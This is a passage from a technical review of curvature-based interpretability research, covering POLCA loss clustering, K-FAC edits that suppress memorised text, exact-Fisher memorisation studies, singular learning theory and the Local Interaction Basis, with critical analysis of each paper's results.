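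A larger gap is that a few dozen directions can't capture all the movement of millions of weights. The shares add up to the full change in loss only if training stays mostly within the chosen directions, and the paper doesn't give the fraction of the change that those directions cover.

### From curves to clusters

A token's projected loss along a direction is the running sum of its shares over training. It shows how much movement along that direction has raised or lowered the token's loss so far. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard the tokens whose projected loss rose, then cluster the remaining curves by similarity with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that leaves outliers ungrouped. A token can be in a different cluster for each direction, which allows for polygenic predictions, those that depend on several mechanisms. In effect, each of POLCA's candidate mechanisms is a direction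 together with a cluster of tokens.

To date a breakthrough in a curve f, they find the time t with the largest value of

f(t + Δ) − 2f(t) + f(t − Δ)

with Δ set to 100 steps. If the average time for a cluster falls after the overall loss has flattened, the cluster has a hidden breakthrough.

This definition is looser than it sounds, because every curve, even one that declines very gradually, has a time at which the formula is largest. The test depends on when the curve bends, not how sharply. On a falling curve, the formula as printed also picks out the point where the drop levels off rather than where it starts, so a drop that began before the overall loss flattened could count as hidden.

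### Three-digit addition

In the main test, a three-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters learned to add two three-digit numbers. For 907 + 526, it has to produce the digits 1, 4, 3 and 3. The model learns the four digit positions at different rates, so their ordinary loss curves are easy to tell apart. Carrying is harder to see in these curves, because digits that need a carry have similar loss curves to those that don't.

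Kangaslahti and colleagues trained the model for 10,000 steps and collected 50 directions, one every 200 steps. They then clustered 5,000 output digits and looked for the cluster with the highest percentage of carries. They counted a breakthrough as hidden if it came after step 1,000.

| What they clustered | Carries in the best cluster | Share of all carries it contains | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
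|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 51.4% | 77.1% | 0% |
| Per-weight allocation, 50 largest weights | 79.2% | 77.2% | 1.9% |
| Empirical Fisher along POLCA's directions | 66.4% | 94.7% | 28.4% |
| POLCA, first-order only | 94.8% | 76.7% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 73.6% | 35.5% |
| POLCA, checkpoints in random order | 85.6% | 69.9% | 30.4% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90.2% | 65.5% | 3.1% |

The analysis included only clusters whose carries were mostly in the tens and hundreds places. If the numbers are random, about 47% of those digits need a carry, so the exact-loss result of 51.4% is close to chance.

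The 97.3% figure is a maximum over all the clusters from up to 50 directions, while exact loss gives only one set of clusters, so POLCA had many more chances to produce a good one. Every cluster had to contain at least 150 digits, so luck can't explain the result, but the comparison with exact loss exaggerates the method's benefit. Kangaslahti and colleagues also knew which skill they were looking for. Someone without labels would have to work out which of the many clusters was worth examining.

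The per-weight comparison is also weak because it used 50 single weights out of 9.5 million, while each POLCA direction can involve every weight. Random directions are a fairer baseline, and they gave a cluster that was 90.2% carries. So most of the improvement over exact loss comes from splitting the loss along many directions, whatever the directions are.

It is doubtful that the remaining seven points are due to the Hessian. When the checkpoints were taken in random order, the resulting directions still had high curvature, but the best cluster was less pure than with random directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues tried several other sets of directions, kept the one that worked best on this task, and tuned the clustering on the same task. The table's figures have no error bars.

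The Hessian does seem to help find late breakthroughs. They appear in 30–36% of POLCA's clusters with either ordering of the checkpoints, but in only 3.1% of clusters when the directions are random. A random direction mixes together many of the things the model is learning, so its curves probably bend early in training, when most of the learning happens. Directions from late checkpoints can isolate smaller changes. However, the paper reports purity and timing separately, so it isn't clear how many of the late breakthroughs correspond to a recognisable skill.

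The empirical Fisher version used the same directions as POLCA but squared each token's gradient along them, ignoring the sign and how far the weights moved. Its best cluster had only 66.4% carries. For separating carries, whether the loss on a token fell or rose was more informative than how sensitive it was, which is relevant to the other methods that rely on sensitivity.

### Wikipedia text

An earlier workshop paper, *Loss in the Crowd* (2024), tested POLCA only on arithmetic. The full paper adds a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues dropped four of 30 directions because the mean loss rose along them. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label.

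To label a cluster, they tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. A label was simple if one or two tags covered at least 70% of the cluster at a given position. They then refined the labels by hand, using the ten examples closest to the cluster's centre. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Two other clusters moved in opposite directions along the same parameter direction. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar phrases with other roles, such as items in a list.

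This is better than the result from exact loss, which gave only two clusters, one for repeated padding tokens and one for continuing a noun. But the 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret without knowing how often random groups of tokens would get a simple label. Each direction also needed only one cluster with a simple label to count, and some of the clusters are trivial, such as one for repeated line breaks.

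For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded an average of 53% of the tokens because the projected loss on those tokens rose, compared with 47% in the addition experiment. They take this to mean that any one direction is irrelevant to many tokens. But a direction with no consistent effect on learning would also raise the loss on about half of the tokens.

The exact-loss baseline might do better on larger models. On Wikipedia it showed breakthroughs only very early in training, but Wang and colleagues found tokens in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that improved suddenly much later, without splitting the loss by direction. Nobody seems to have run POLCA on a model of that size. It needs many closely spaced checkpoints as well as the Hessian calculations, though Kangaslahti and colleagues think directions that take less compute to find would work nearly as well.

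### Do the steepest directions do the learning?

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) found a serious problem with Gur-Ari and colleagues' idea. They trained networks normally until the gradient had moved into the top subspace, then kept only the part of each update inside it. If almost all of the gradient lies in that subspace, these steps should lower the loss almost as much as full steps, but the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed that part of each update, training worked as well as before. The networks could still have improved when the updates were changed, since a small transformer was only 69% accurate at that point.

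Song and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss, which they liken to a steep-sided valley with a gently sloping floor. For example, if the loss is ½(1000x² + y²), the gradient at the point (0.01, 0.5) is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. Random noise in training keeps pushing x slightly away from zero, so the gradient keeps pointing across the valley even though progress depends on y. When they removed the noise by computing each gradient on all the data, the gradient left the top subspace almost immediately.

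Later work supports this. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, proved for quadratic losses that some step sizes raise the loss inside the top subspace and lower it outside. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several machines train a network together. *BSFA* (2025) found that updates in the top subspace mainly affect stability, while updates outside it determine how fast the network learns.

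The problem may be worse for POLCA's models, which were trained with a version of the Adam optimiser. Song and colleagues measured how strongly different optimisers follow the gradient inside and outside the top subspace. For Adam with momentum on a small transformer, the effective learning rate was 0.0004 inside the subspace and 2.66 outside it.

Kangaslahti and colleagues cite this work and agree that the very top eigenvectors probably reflect oscillation. They therefore filter out directions along which the mean loss rises. This helps, but a direction that only oscillates could still pass the filter by chance, perhaps half the time. On Wikipedia, the filter kept 26 of 30 directions, so most of them probably did contribute to learning at some point. In the valley example, though, x would also pass if it started far from zero, because the loss along it falls quickly at first. After that,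 the loss along x would only oscillate, and any apparent late breakthrough would be part of that oscillation.

They also argue that later directions are more likely to reflect lasting changes. This is plausible for addition, where there are only about ten possible answers. If the top subspace has about ten dimensions and stays roughly the same, most of the 50 directions must lie outside it. The Wikipedia model chooses among thousands of tokens, so all 30 of its directions could be inside its top subspace. One test would be to restrict training to POLCA's directions and check whether the model still learns to carry.

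The individual directions might not be meaningful even if the subspace is. Gur-Ari and colleagues noticed that single eigenvectors sometimes rotate quickly while the subspace they span stays the same, so the direction POLCA keeps can depend on when the checkpoint was saved. POLCA also requires its directions to be perpendicular, but mechanisms in superposition are not. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the best choice of directions an open question. Clustering reduces the problem, because two skills that share a direction can still end up in different clusters if the model learns them at different times. If the model learns them together, POLCA will probably merge them.

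## Splitting weight matrices by average curvature: the K-FAC basis

POLCA uses only a few dozen of the most sharply curved directions. Merullo and colleagues use the whole range of curvature, including the nearly flat directions, to find which parts of a model's weights are used to recite memorised training data. In each weight matrix, they rank the parts by how much a small change to each would affect the model's predictions, averaged over a large sample of text.

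### K-FAC for one weight matrix

The average Fisher matrix is too large to compute even for a single weight matrix. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, so its block of the Fisher matrix has about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ entries. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, an approximation that needs only two much smaller matrices, to speed up training. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls K-FAC arguably one of the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning.

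Suppose the weight matrix W turns an activation vector a into the output Wa. Draw an answer from the model's own predictions, and let g be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to that output. Now move W a small distance ε along the matrix uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. The output changes by ε(v · a)u, so the log-probability changes by ε(u · g)(v · a). The Fisher curvature along uvᵀ is the average square of this change, leaving out ε:

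E[(u · g)²(v · a)²]

K-FAC treats the gradients and the activations as if they were independent, so the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

E[(u · g)²] × E[(v · a)²] = (uᵀGu)(vᵀAv)

Here G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ] are the second moments of the gradients and the activations. The Fisher block becomes the Kronecker product G ⊗ A, in which the entry for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is Gᵢₖ × Aⱼₗ. In the example above, G and A together have about 137 million entries.

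The eigenvectors of G ⊗ A then take little computation to find. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then uvᵀ is an eigenvector of G ⊗ A with eigenvalue λμ. Each of these components is a rank-one matrix with the same shape as W. There are as many components as weights in W, and they are all perpendicular.

Martens and Grosse call the independence assumption "a major approximation" and don't expect it to hold exactly in any realistic setting, though it was fairly accurate on a small digit classifier. George, Laurent and colleagues point out in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) that λμ may differ from the true curvature along uvᵀ. Their corrected version keeps the same directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, and they prove that it is never a worse approximation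 overall. In transformers, attention also lets the output at one token affect the predictions at others. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) shows that the usual Kronecker form drops these cross-token terms, so it should be less accurate for transformers. Merullo and colleagues use the uncorrected products λμ and, like most users of K-FAC, ignore interactions between different weight matrices.

### The edit, with a two-by-two example

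Merullo and colleagues edit a weight matrix in four steps:

1. Run a sample of training data through the model and average the activations and gradients to get A and G. For the language models they used about 20 million tokens. This step needs no labels.
2. Find the eigenvectors and write W in the new basis. The coefficient of uᵢvⱼᵀ is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
3. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ and keep them, starting from the top, until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature.
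4. Set the other coefficients to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

For example, let W have the rows (5, −1) and (2, 0). Suppose 80% of the activations are (1, 1) and 20% are (1, −1), and G = diag(0.3, 0.1). Then A has ones on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1.6, and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.4. The eigenvectors of G are u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1).

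| Component | Curvature λμ | Share of total | Coefficient in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 0.48 | 60% | 2.83 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 0.16 | 20% | 1.41 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 0.12 | 15% | 4.24 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 0.04 | 5% | 1.41 |

With a threshold of 75%, the edit keeps the first two components, and the new matrix has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). The output for the common activation (1, 1) is still (4, 2), but the output for the rare activation (1, −1) changes from (6, 2) to (0, 0).

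The edit removes the third component, even though it has the largest coefficient, because the ranking depends only on curvature. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) had already pruned image classifiers in this basis, but it ranked components by curvature multiplied by the squared coefficient. This score estimates how much deleting a component would raise the loss, and it is almost seven times as high for the third component as for the second. Wang and colleagues wanted to shrink a network with as little damage as possible, whereas Merullo and colleagues want to damage one ability. Merullo and colleagues don't report how their edit would have worked with the *EigenDamage* ranking.

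The example also shows how the independence assumption can fail. Suppose the first output affects predictions only on the rare activations. Its average squared gradient could still be 0.3, so K-FAC would give the same table. But the true curvature would be 0 for u₁v₁ᵀ and 0.6 for u₁v₂ᵀ, so the edit would keep a component that has no effect on predictions and delete the most important one.

### Sharp alone, flat on average

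It is surprising at first that memorised data should lie in flat directions, because earlier studies found that the loss curves sharply around memorised examples. This is presumably because a small change to the model's settings can disrupt exact recitation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators. When memorisation begins, the training images that a model copies have higher curvature than those it doesn't, although curvature doesn't indicate how often it will copy a particular image.

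Merullo and colleagues answer that the sharp directions differ between examples and "largely cancel in the average". That can't be literally right, because Fisher curvature along a given direction is never negative, so averaging over examples can dilute it but not cancel it. Off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix can cancel.

Dilution is enough to explain the result. If each of 10,000 passages has a private direction along which its own curvature is 500 and every other passage's is zero, the average curvature along each private direction is 500/10,000 = 0.05. A direction that every passage uses with a curvature of only 1 has an average of 1. A private direction therefore has 500 times the shared direction's curvature on its own passage, but only one-twentieth of it on average.

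The difference matters because dilution depends on how many examples use a direction. A text that appears thousands of times in the training data should be diluted less than one that appears twice, and a very sharp private direction could still rank near the top. Some outputs of the edited 7-billion-parameter model fit this. It still completes "The quick brown fox jumps" correctly and continues the preamble to the US Constitution, and both texts must be extremely common online.

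The argument has a gap, because some of the earlier studies measured how the loss curves as the input changes, not as the weights change. Merullo and colleagues mention this difference in a footnote and consider it unimportant. But a model is often nearly certain of the next token when reciting a memorised passage, and nearly certain predictions have tiny Fisher matrices. Memorised passages could therefore have low curvature in the weights even when measured individually. Merullo and colleagues don't report the weight curvature of individual passages, so their results fit both explanations.

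### What the edited models forget

The main tests used OLMo-2, a family of open language models whose training data are public. Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages that the 7-billion-parameter model could recite, each with a prompt of 64 tokens and a continuation of 48. They used half to tune the edit and half to test it. They also tested it on 512 famous quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The best settings kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23 to 25. (An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.)

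They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, from *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024). BalancedSubnet searches for individual weights to delete that will raise the loss on a list of memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. They also tried plain SVD, which needs no data because it ranks the parts of a matrix by size alone.

| | Unedited | K-FAC | SVD | BalancedSubnet |
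|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Quotations recited at least nearly exactly | 100.0% | 23.8% | 30.4% | 79.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

The result on quotations is the most impressive, because neither K-FAC nor BalancedSubnet had used them. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed the kind of text on its list, while the K-FAC edit also worked on quotations. When given a memorised prompt, BalancedSubnet's model often repeats the word "measure", whereas the K-FAC model usually writes a fluent but different continuation.

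The edit harmed general ability more than it may seem. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) to about that of the unedited 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which is 23.19. BalancedSubnet left the model with slightly worse perplexity, but kept its rankings of the most likely next tokens closer to the original model's (0.97 against 0.91, where 1 is identical).

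The edit doesn't completely erase memorised text either. In a test that shifts the position of the prompt, the average length of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim full removal, and they expect some of the text to return after further training.

Their experiment with a vision transformer, an image classifier with 86 million parameters, gives clearer evidence that the edit specifically removes memorisation. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising them. They then edited the first and last MLP blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature. After the edit, the model gave the memorised label for 3.5% of the randomly labelled images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Damage alone wouldn't make the model start giving correct labels it had never seen for these images.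 Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%, although a model trained without random labels reached 77.2%.

SVD reduced the memorised labels to the same 3.5% as the curvature basis, but it recovered fewer correct labels (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new images (67.8%).

### From recitation to reasoning

Language models also do many things that are neither pure recitation nor pure reasoning. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7-billion-parameter model on a range of tasks and calculated how much of its original accuracy it kept.

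| Kind of task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The drop in arithmetic can be specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

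Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It fell by 78% relative to the original model on questions about companies' chief executives, but hardly changed on questions about countries' largest cities. We would expect this pattern from dilution, though Merullo and colleagues ranked the facts by an indirect measure of frequency taken from an older model.

The ranges in the table cover only some of the benchmarks, and the full results are messier. On one test of multistep arithmetic, the model kept only 40% of its accuracy. The 106% for logical reasoning comes from a test of true-or-false expressions, where accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Both scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions, so the gain is 12 extra correct answers and could easily be luck. The broad order is still convincing because the gaps between reasoning, arithmetic and recitation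 are large.

Merullo and colleagues connect this order to how strongly each task's activations point along different parts of the spectrum. They split the activation eigenvectors into bands by curvature and compared the size of the activations in each band for memorised and ordinary text. At the input to the MLP block in layer 22, activations were 23% larger for memorised text in the bottom half of the spectrum and 26% larger for ordinary text in the top tenth.

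The same ratios roughly predict which tasks the edit will damage. In the edited layers, memorised text produced activations about 1.6 times as large in the bottom half as open-book science questions did, and the edit barely affected performance on those questions. Simple sums activated the bottom half more than ordinary text did, and the edit badly damaged performance on them. The published comparison covers only four tasks and includes no overall measure of how well the ratios predict the damage. The relationship also holds partly by construction, since deleting directions should do most harm to tasks whose activations lie along them.

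*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues did this work, compares the model's arithmetic to the way people use memorised multiplication tables. But the model could instead compute sums with a precise general method that relatively few texts require, and the directions for that method would have low average curvature without storing any memories. Arithmetic also has only one right answer, so errors in the weights may simply be more likely to spoil it. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out precise structure. BalancedSubnet's results suggest that recitation and arithmetic are at least partly separable. Its model kept 90% of its accuracy on a set of school word problems, compared with 66% for K-FAC, although it recited far more of the quotations.

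### How much depends on curvature

The text experiments don't clearly show that the edit works because of curvature. SVD did about as well as K-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model. The difference in exact recitation, 16.1% against 17.5%, is about 82 quotations against 90, which is too small to mean much. K-FAC did better on near-exact recitation and on the 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of quotations intact and SVD left 39.6%.

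SVD might work because it finds directions similar to K-FAC's. If training concentrates a matrix's large singular values on the most common activation directions, cutting the small ones removes much the same part of the matrix as the K-FAC edit. Merullo and colleagues suggest this but don't test it. They also don't report scores on reasoning or arithmetic for the SVD edit, so we can't tell whether the order from recitation to reasoning is specific to curvature or would appear after any edit that removes small or rarely used parts of these layers.

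The method also depends partly on labels. K-FAC itself needs no list of memorised text, but Merullo and colleagues used one to choose which layers to edit and how much to keep. Goodfire acknowledges this, calls the method potentially "heavy-handed" and hopes that future versions will choose these settings from unlabelled data. The result on quotations still holds, because they played no part in the tuning. But low curvature alone isn't enough to locate memorised text, because the researcher also has to know where in the network to look.

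As an interpretability method, the K-FAC basis gives much less detail than NPEFF or L3D. A single matrix has tens of millions of components, and Merullo and colleagues describe only broad bands of them, such as the top tenth or the bottom half. They don't link any component to a particular fact or skill. This would be hard at the flat end. When several eigenvalues are nearly equal, their eigenvectors are close to arbitrary, and a slightly different sample of text could produce different ones.

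How well the bands separate also depends on training. In the vision experiments, stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, usually sharpened the difference between the bands. A model trained differently might not store memorized data in a band that is so easy to separate.

### Tests with the exact Fisher matrix

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, applied the same idea to networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, so their results don't depend on K-FAC's independence assumption. They attribute the effect to dilution. If a direction matters to only one example, its average curvature shrinks in proportion to the number of examples.

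In their first experiment, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training set of a small image classifier. When they kept only about 45 of the top eigenvectors in the first layer, the classifier was almost as accurate as before on real photographs but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together as they kept more eigenvectors, so the same procedure didn't separate them.

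Wrongly labelled photographs were harder to separate. Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels, then computed one Fisher matrix from only the correctly labelled photographs and another from a sample of the whole training set. In one of the later layers, the edit worked well with the first matrix and much less well with the second. When they edited all the layers together, it worked only with the first. A researcher would therefore need to know already which examples the model had memorised to get the best results.

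They also measured how many examples contribute to each eigenvector. If cᵢ is the curvature that example i contributes along it, the participation ratio for n examples is

(Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²)

The ratio is 1 if all the examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the experiment with noise images, it fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Real photographs dominated the top and noise images dominated the bottom, as the dilution account predicts. But in the experiment with wrong labels, the correctly and wrongly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum. A wrongly labelled photograph of a dog still contains a dog, so the network probably processes it with much of the same machinery as any other photograph.

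Memorised examples sometimes share more directions in the weights than the theory assumes. Bernstein and colleagues took the Fisher matrix of a single noise image and deleted its top nine directions from the weights. Accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6% on average, so the noise images must share some directions. Accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. When they did the same with a wrongly labelled photograph, the network still gave 99.8% of such photographs their memorised labels, so those memories were much more separate.

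The most encouraging result comes from a small transformer with three blocks that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Early in training it could do this for new rules, but it later memorised the rules in its training data and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the top eigenvectors in the second block's MLP recovered about half of the lost ability. The same edit to any other part of the network made it worse on both old and new rules.

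Bernstein and colleagues also worked out a linear model that shows when such an edit should help. It has r useful features and d irrelevant ones, and it learns from n examples, some with wrong labels. With limited data, the model uses the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels. Deleting those features after training reduces its expected squared error by

σ² × d / (n − r − d − 1)

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 100 irrelevant ones, the reduction is about 11% of σ².

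This assumes that the researcher can tell the two kinds of feature apart. If each irrelevant feature has a variance of 1, a useful feature can be distinguished only if its variance is above 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is about 1.32 in this example. The eigenvectors mix useful features of lower variance with the irrelevant ones, so deleting the flat directions removes some of both. When few labels are wrong, deletion does more harm than good, and it is best to keep every direction. The same trade-off could explain why the edited language model lost rare facts along with the recited passages.

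## Using flat directions: the Local Interaction Basis and susceptibilities

Merullo and colleagues look for memorised text in directions that are flat on average. Other directions are flat because moving the weights along them doesn't change the function the network computes. The Local Interaction Basis is an attempt to remove this freedom to change the weights from the description of a network. Susceptibilities make use of it instead. Researchers let the weights vary within the low-loss region around their trained values and record which parts of the network and which predictions change together.

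### When second derivatives are not enough

A network is degenerate if many nearby settings of its weights compute the same function. In an attention head, for example, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. The Hessian at the trained weights then has eigenvalues of zero, so it is singular. Counting those zeros can give the wrong measure of how much freedom the weights have.

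If a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, its squared error for an input of 1 and a correct output of 0 is (ab)². At a = b = 0, all the first and second derivatives are zero, so the quadratic approximation to the loss is flat in every direction. But the loss itself stays at zero only along the two axes, where at least one weight is zero. If both weights move to 0.5, it rises to 0.0625.

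Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for degenerate models, measures freedom by volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. Each such weight adds ½ to λ, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. The table compares this number with the rank of the Hessian for several losses with two weights.

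| Loss | Rank of the Hessian at a = b = 0 | Effective parameters (2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 2 | 2 |
| (a + b)² | 1 | 1 |
| a⁴ | 0 | 0.5 |
| (ab)² | 0 | 1 |

For (ab)², the low-loss area inside the square from −1 to 1 is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The logarithm changes too slowly to affect the exponent, which is still ½. The count of one effective parameter also matches the Hessian on the cross away from the origin. At (1, 0), for instance, changing b raises the loss, while changing a leaves it at zero.

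The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner with unlimited data, which favours solutions with a low λ because they occupy more volume. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) adapts the theory to real networks. It replaces the training loss with the average squared difference between the changed network's outputs and the original's, since different functions can have the same training loss. It also keeps ε at a fixed size, so that a direction still counts as free if moving along it changes the outputs too little to matter.

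The choice of ε can change how many parameters a weight counts as. If the loss is 0.01w² + w⁴, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. The weight counts as half a parameter when ε is far above 0.0001, because the quartic term dominates there, and as a whole parameter when ε is far below it. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the right choice of ε an open problem.

### Where the freedom comes from

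Bushnaq and colleagues argue that degeneracy hides a network's real structure, because some of the weights that a researcher tries to interpret have no effect. They name three sources, which they don't expect to be a complete list:

- The activations in a layer span too few dimensions. If two neurons always have equal activations, a neuron in the next layer with weights of 3 and 1 on them behaves exactly as it would with weights of 2 and 2. Each missing dimension creates one free direction for every neuron in the next layer.
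- The gradients passed back to a layer span too few dimensions. If later layers ignore some direction in a layer's output, the weights that write to that direction have no effect, at least to second order.
- Neurons fire together. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If several are active on exactly the same inputs, the network can mix their signals and unmix them in the next layer. A group of n such neurons can have up to n² free directions, compared with n for neurons that fire separately.

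The network with loss (ab)² has the first two at once when a and b are both zero. Because a is zero, the activation between the two weights is always zero, so changing b alone doesn't change the loss. Because b is zero, nothing later depends on that activation, so changing a alone doesn't change the loss either. But once a moves away from zero, changing b does change the loss, so the loss isn't flat across the whole plane spanned by the two directions.

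To address this, Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing the network in a way that doesn't change when the weights move along these free directions. They expect such a description to have fewer interactions between its parts, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned the idea into a practical method, which deals with the first two sources of freedom. It rewrites the activations in each layer as follows:

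1. Centre the activations over a dataset and find their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to a variance of 1.
2. Start from the last layer, whose principal components serve as its features, and work backward. On every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to this layer's rescaled activations.
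3. Stack the Jacobians from all the inputs into one tall matrix and apply singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions in the current layer, ordered by how strongly they affect the next one.
4. Drop the directions with almost no effect, and multiply each of the others by its singular value. The results are this layer's features.

Suppose a layer has three activations. The first has a standard deviation of 10, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and the third is always zero. The next layer computes 3 times the second plus 5 times the third. Principal component analysis (PCA) would rank the first activation highest, although the next layer doesn't use it. The first step of the Local Interaction Basis drops the third activation because it never varies, despite its large weight. The Jacobian for the remaining two is (0, 3), so the last step drops the first activation,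 leaving only the second.

The theory behind the method assumes that activations and gradients are independent, as K-FAC does. Unlike NPEFF and L3D, the method returns directions in activation space, and at most as many as the layer has dimensions, so it can't represent superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues knew this and chose to test the simpler possibility first.

They also estimated how strongly each feature affects each feature in the next layer, then removed the weakest interactions until the network's performance dropped. They compared the number of interactions left with the number left under plain PCA.

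### Good results on small networks, weak ones on language models

The first test used five small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. Researchers already understood how such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Across the middle layers of the five networks, Bushnaq and colleagues counted about 14 features that seemed irrelevant to the output when they used PCA, and three when they used their own method.

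The new basis's features were hardly easier to interpret than PCA's. Among the top ten features in each layer, 74 of 150 mostly followed a single frequency, compared with 68 for PCA. One of the five networks accounts for the whole difference, and on the other four PCA was slightly ahead, at 63 to 61. The new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three.

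The second test was more successful. It used five small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifiers were only about 47% accurate. One of them, which had two hidden layers of 60 neurons each, needed just 25 interactions between each pair of layers in the new basis to stay within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy. With PCA, all five classifiers needed more interactions in every layer than they did in the new basis.

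The method also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several directions. To test this interpretation, Bushnaq and colleagues set each image's value along the direction to the average for its correct group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

Some gain was inevitable because the intervention gives the network part of the answer. The original network put 88.2% of images in the correct group. If the intervention corrected the group for the remaining images and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise to about 47.6/0.882 = 54.0%. The actual accuracy is very close to this, so the direction seems to carry nearly all of the distinction between groups and little else that the network needs.

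The method achieved much less on language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80–95% of the interactions with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they admit is a large increase. Their basis did slightly better, but the results were noisy. The first four features they examined encoded a token's position in the text, and PCA found nearly the same ones. Most of the others made little sense. For example, one responded strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, but also to words that were neither.

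They suspect that the method failed because language models store more features than they have dimensions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the amount of data may also have mattered. They computed the GPT-2 Jacobians on about 512,000 tokens, but used 10 million tokens for TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model. On TinyStories-1M, their basis consistently needed fewer interactions than PCA in the attention and MLP layers. Even so, they concluded that a similar improvement on GPT-2 wouldn't make its interactions simple enough to understand.

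### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities don't require a basis. They come from physics, where researchers learn about a material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring its response. In *Structural Inference* (2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues ask how each attention head would respond to a slight change in the mixture of training data.

The response is a property of a whole cloud of weight settings around the trained weights θ*. The probability of each setting is proportional to

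exp(−nβL(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²)

where L is the average loss. A larger nβ keeps the cloud closer to low-loss settings, and a larger γ keeps it closer to θ*. The cloud is wide along flat directions and narrow along steep ones.

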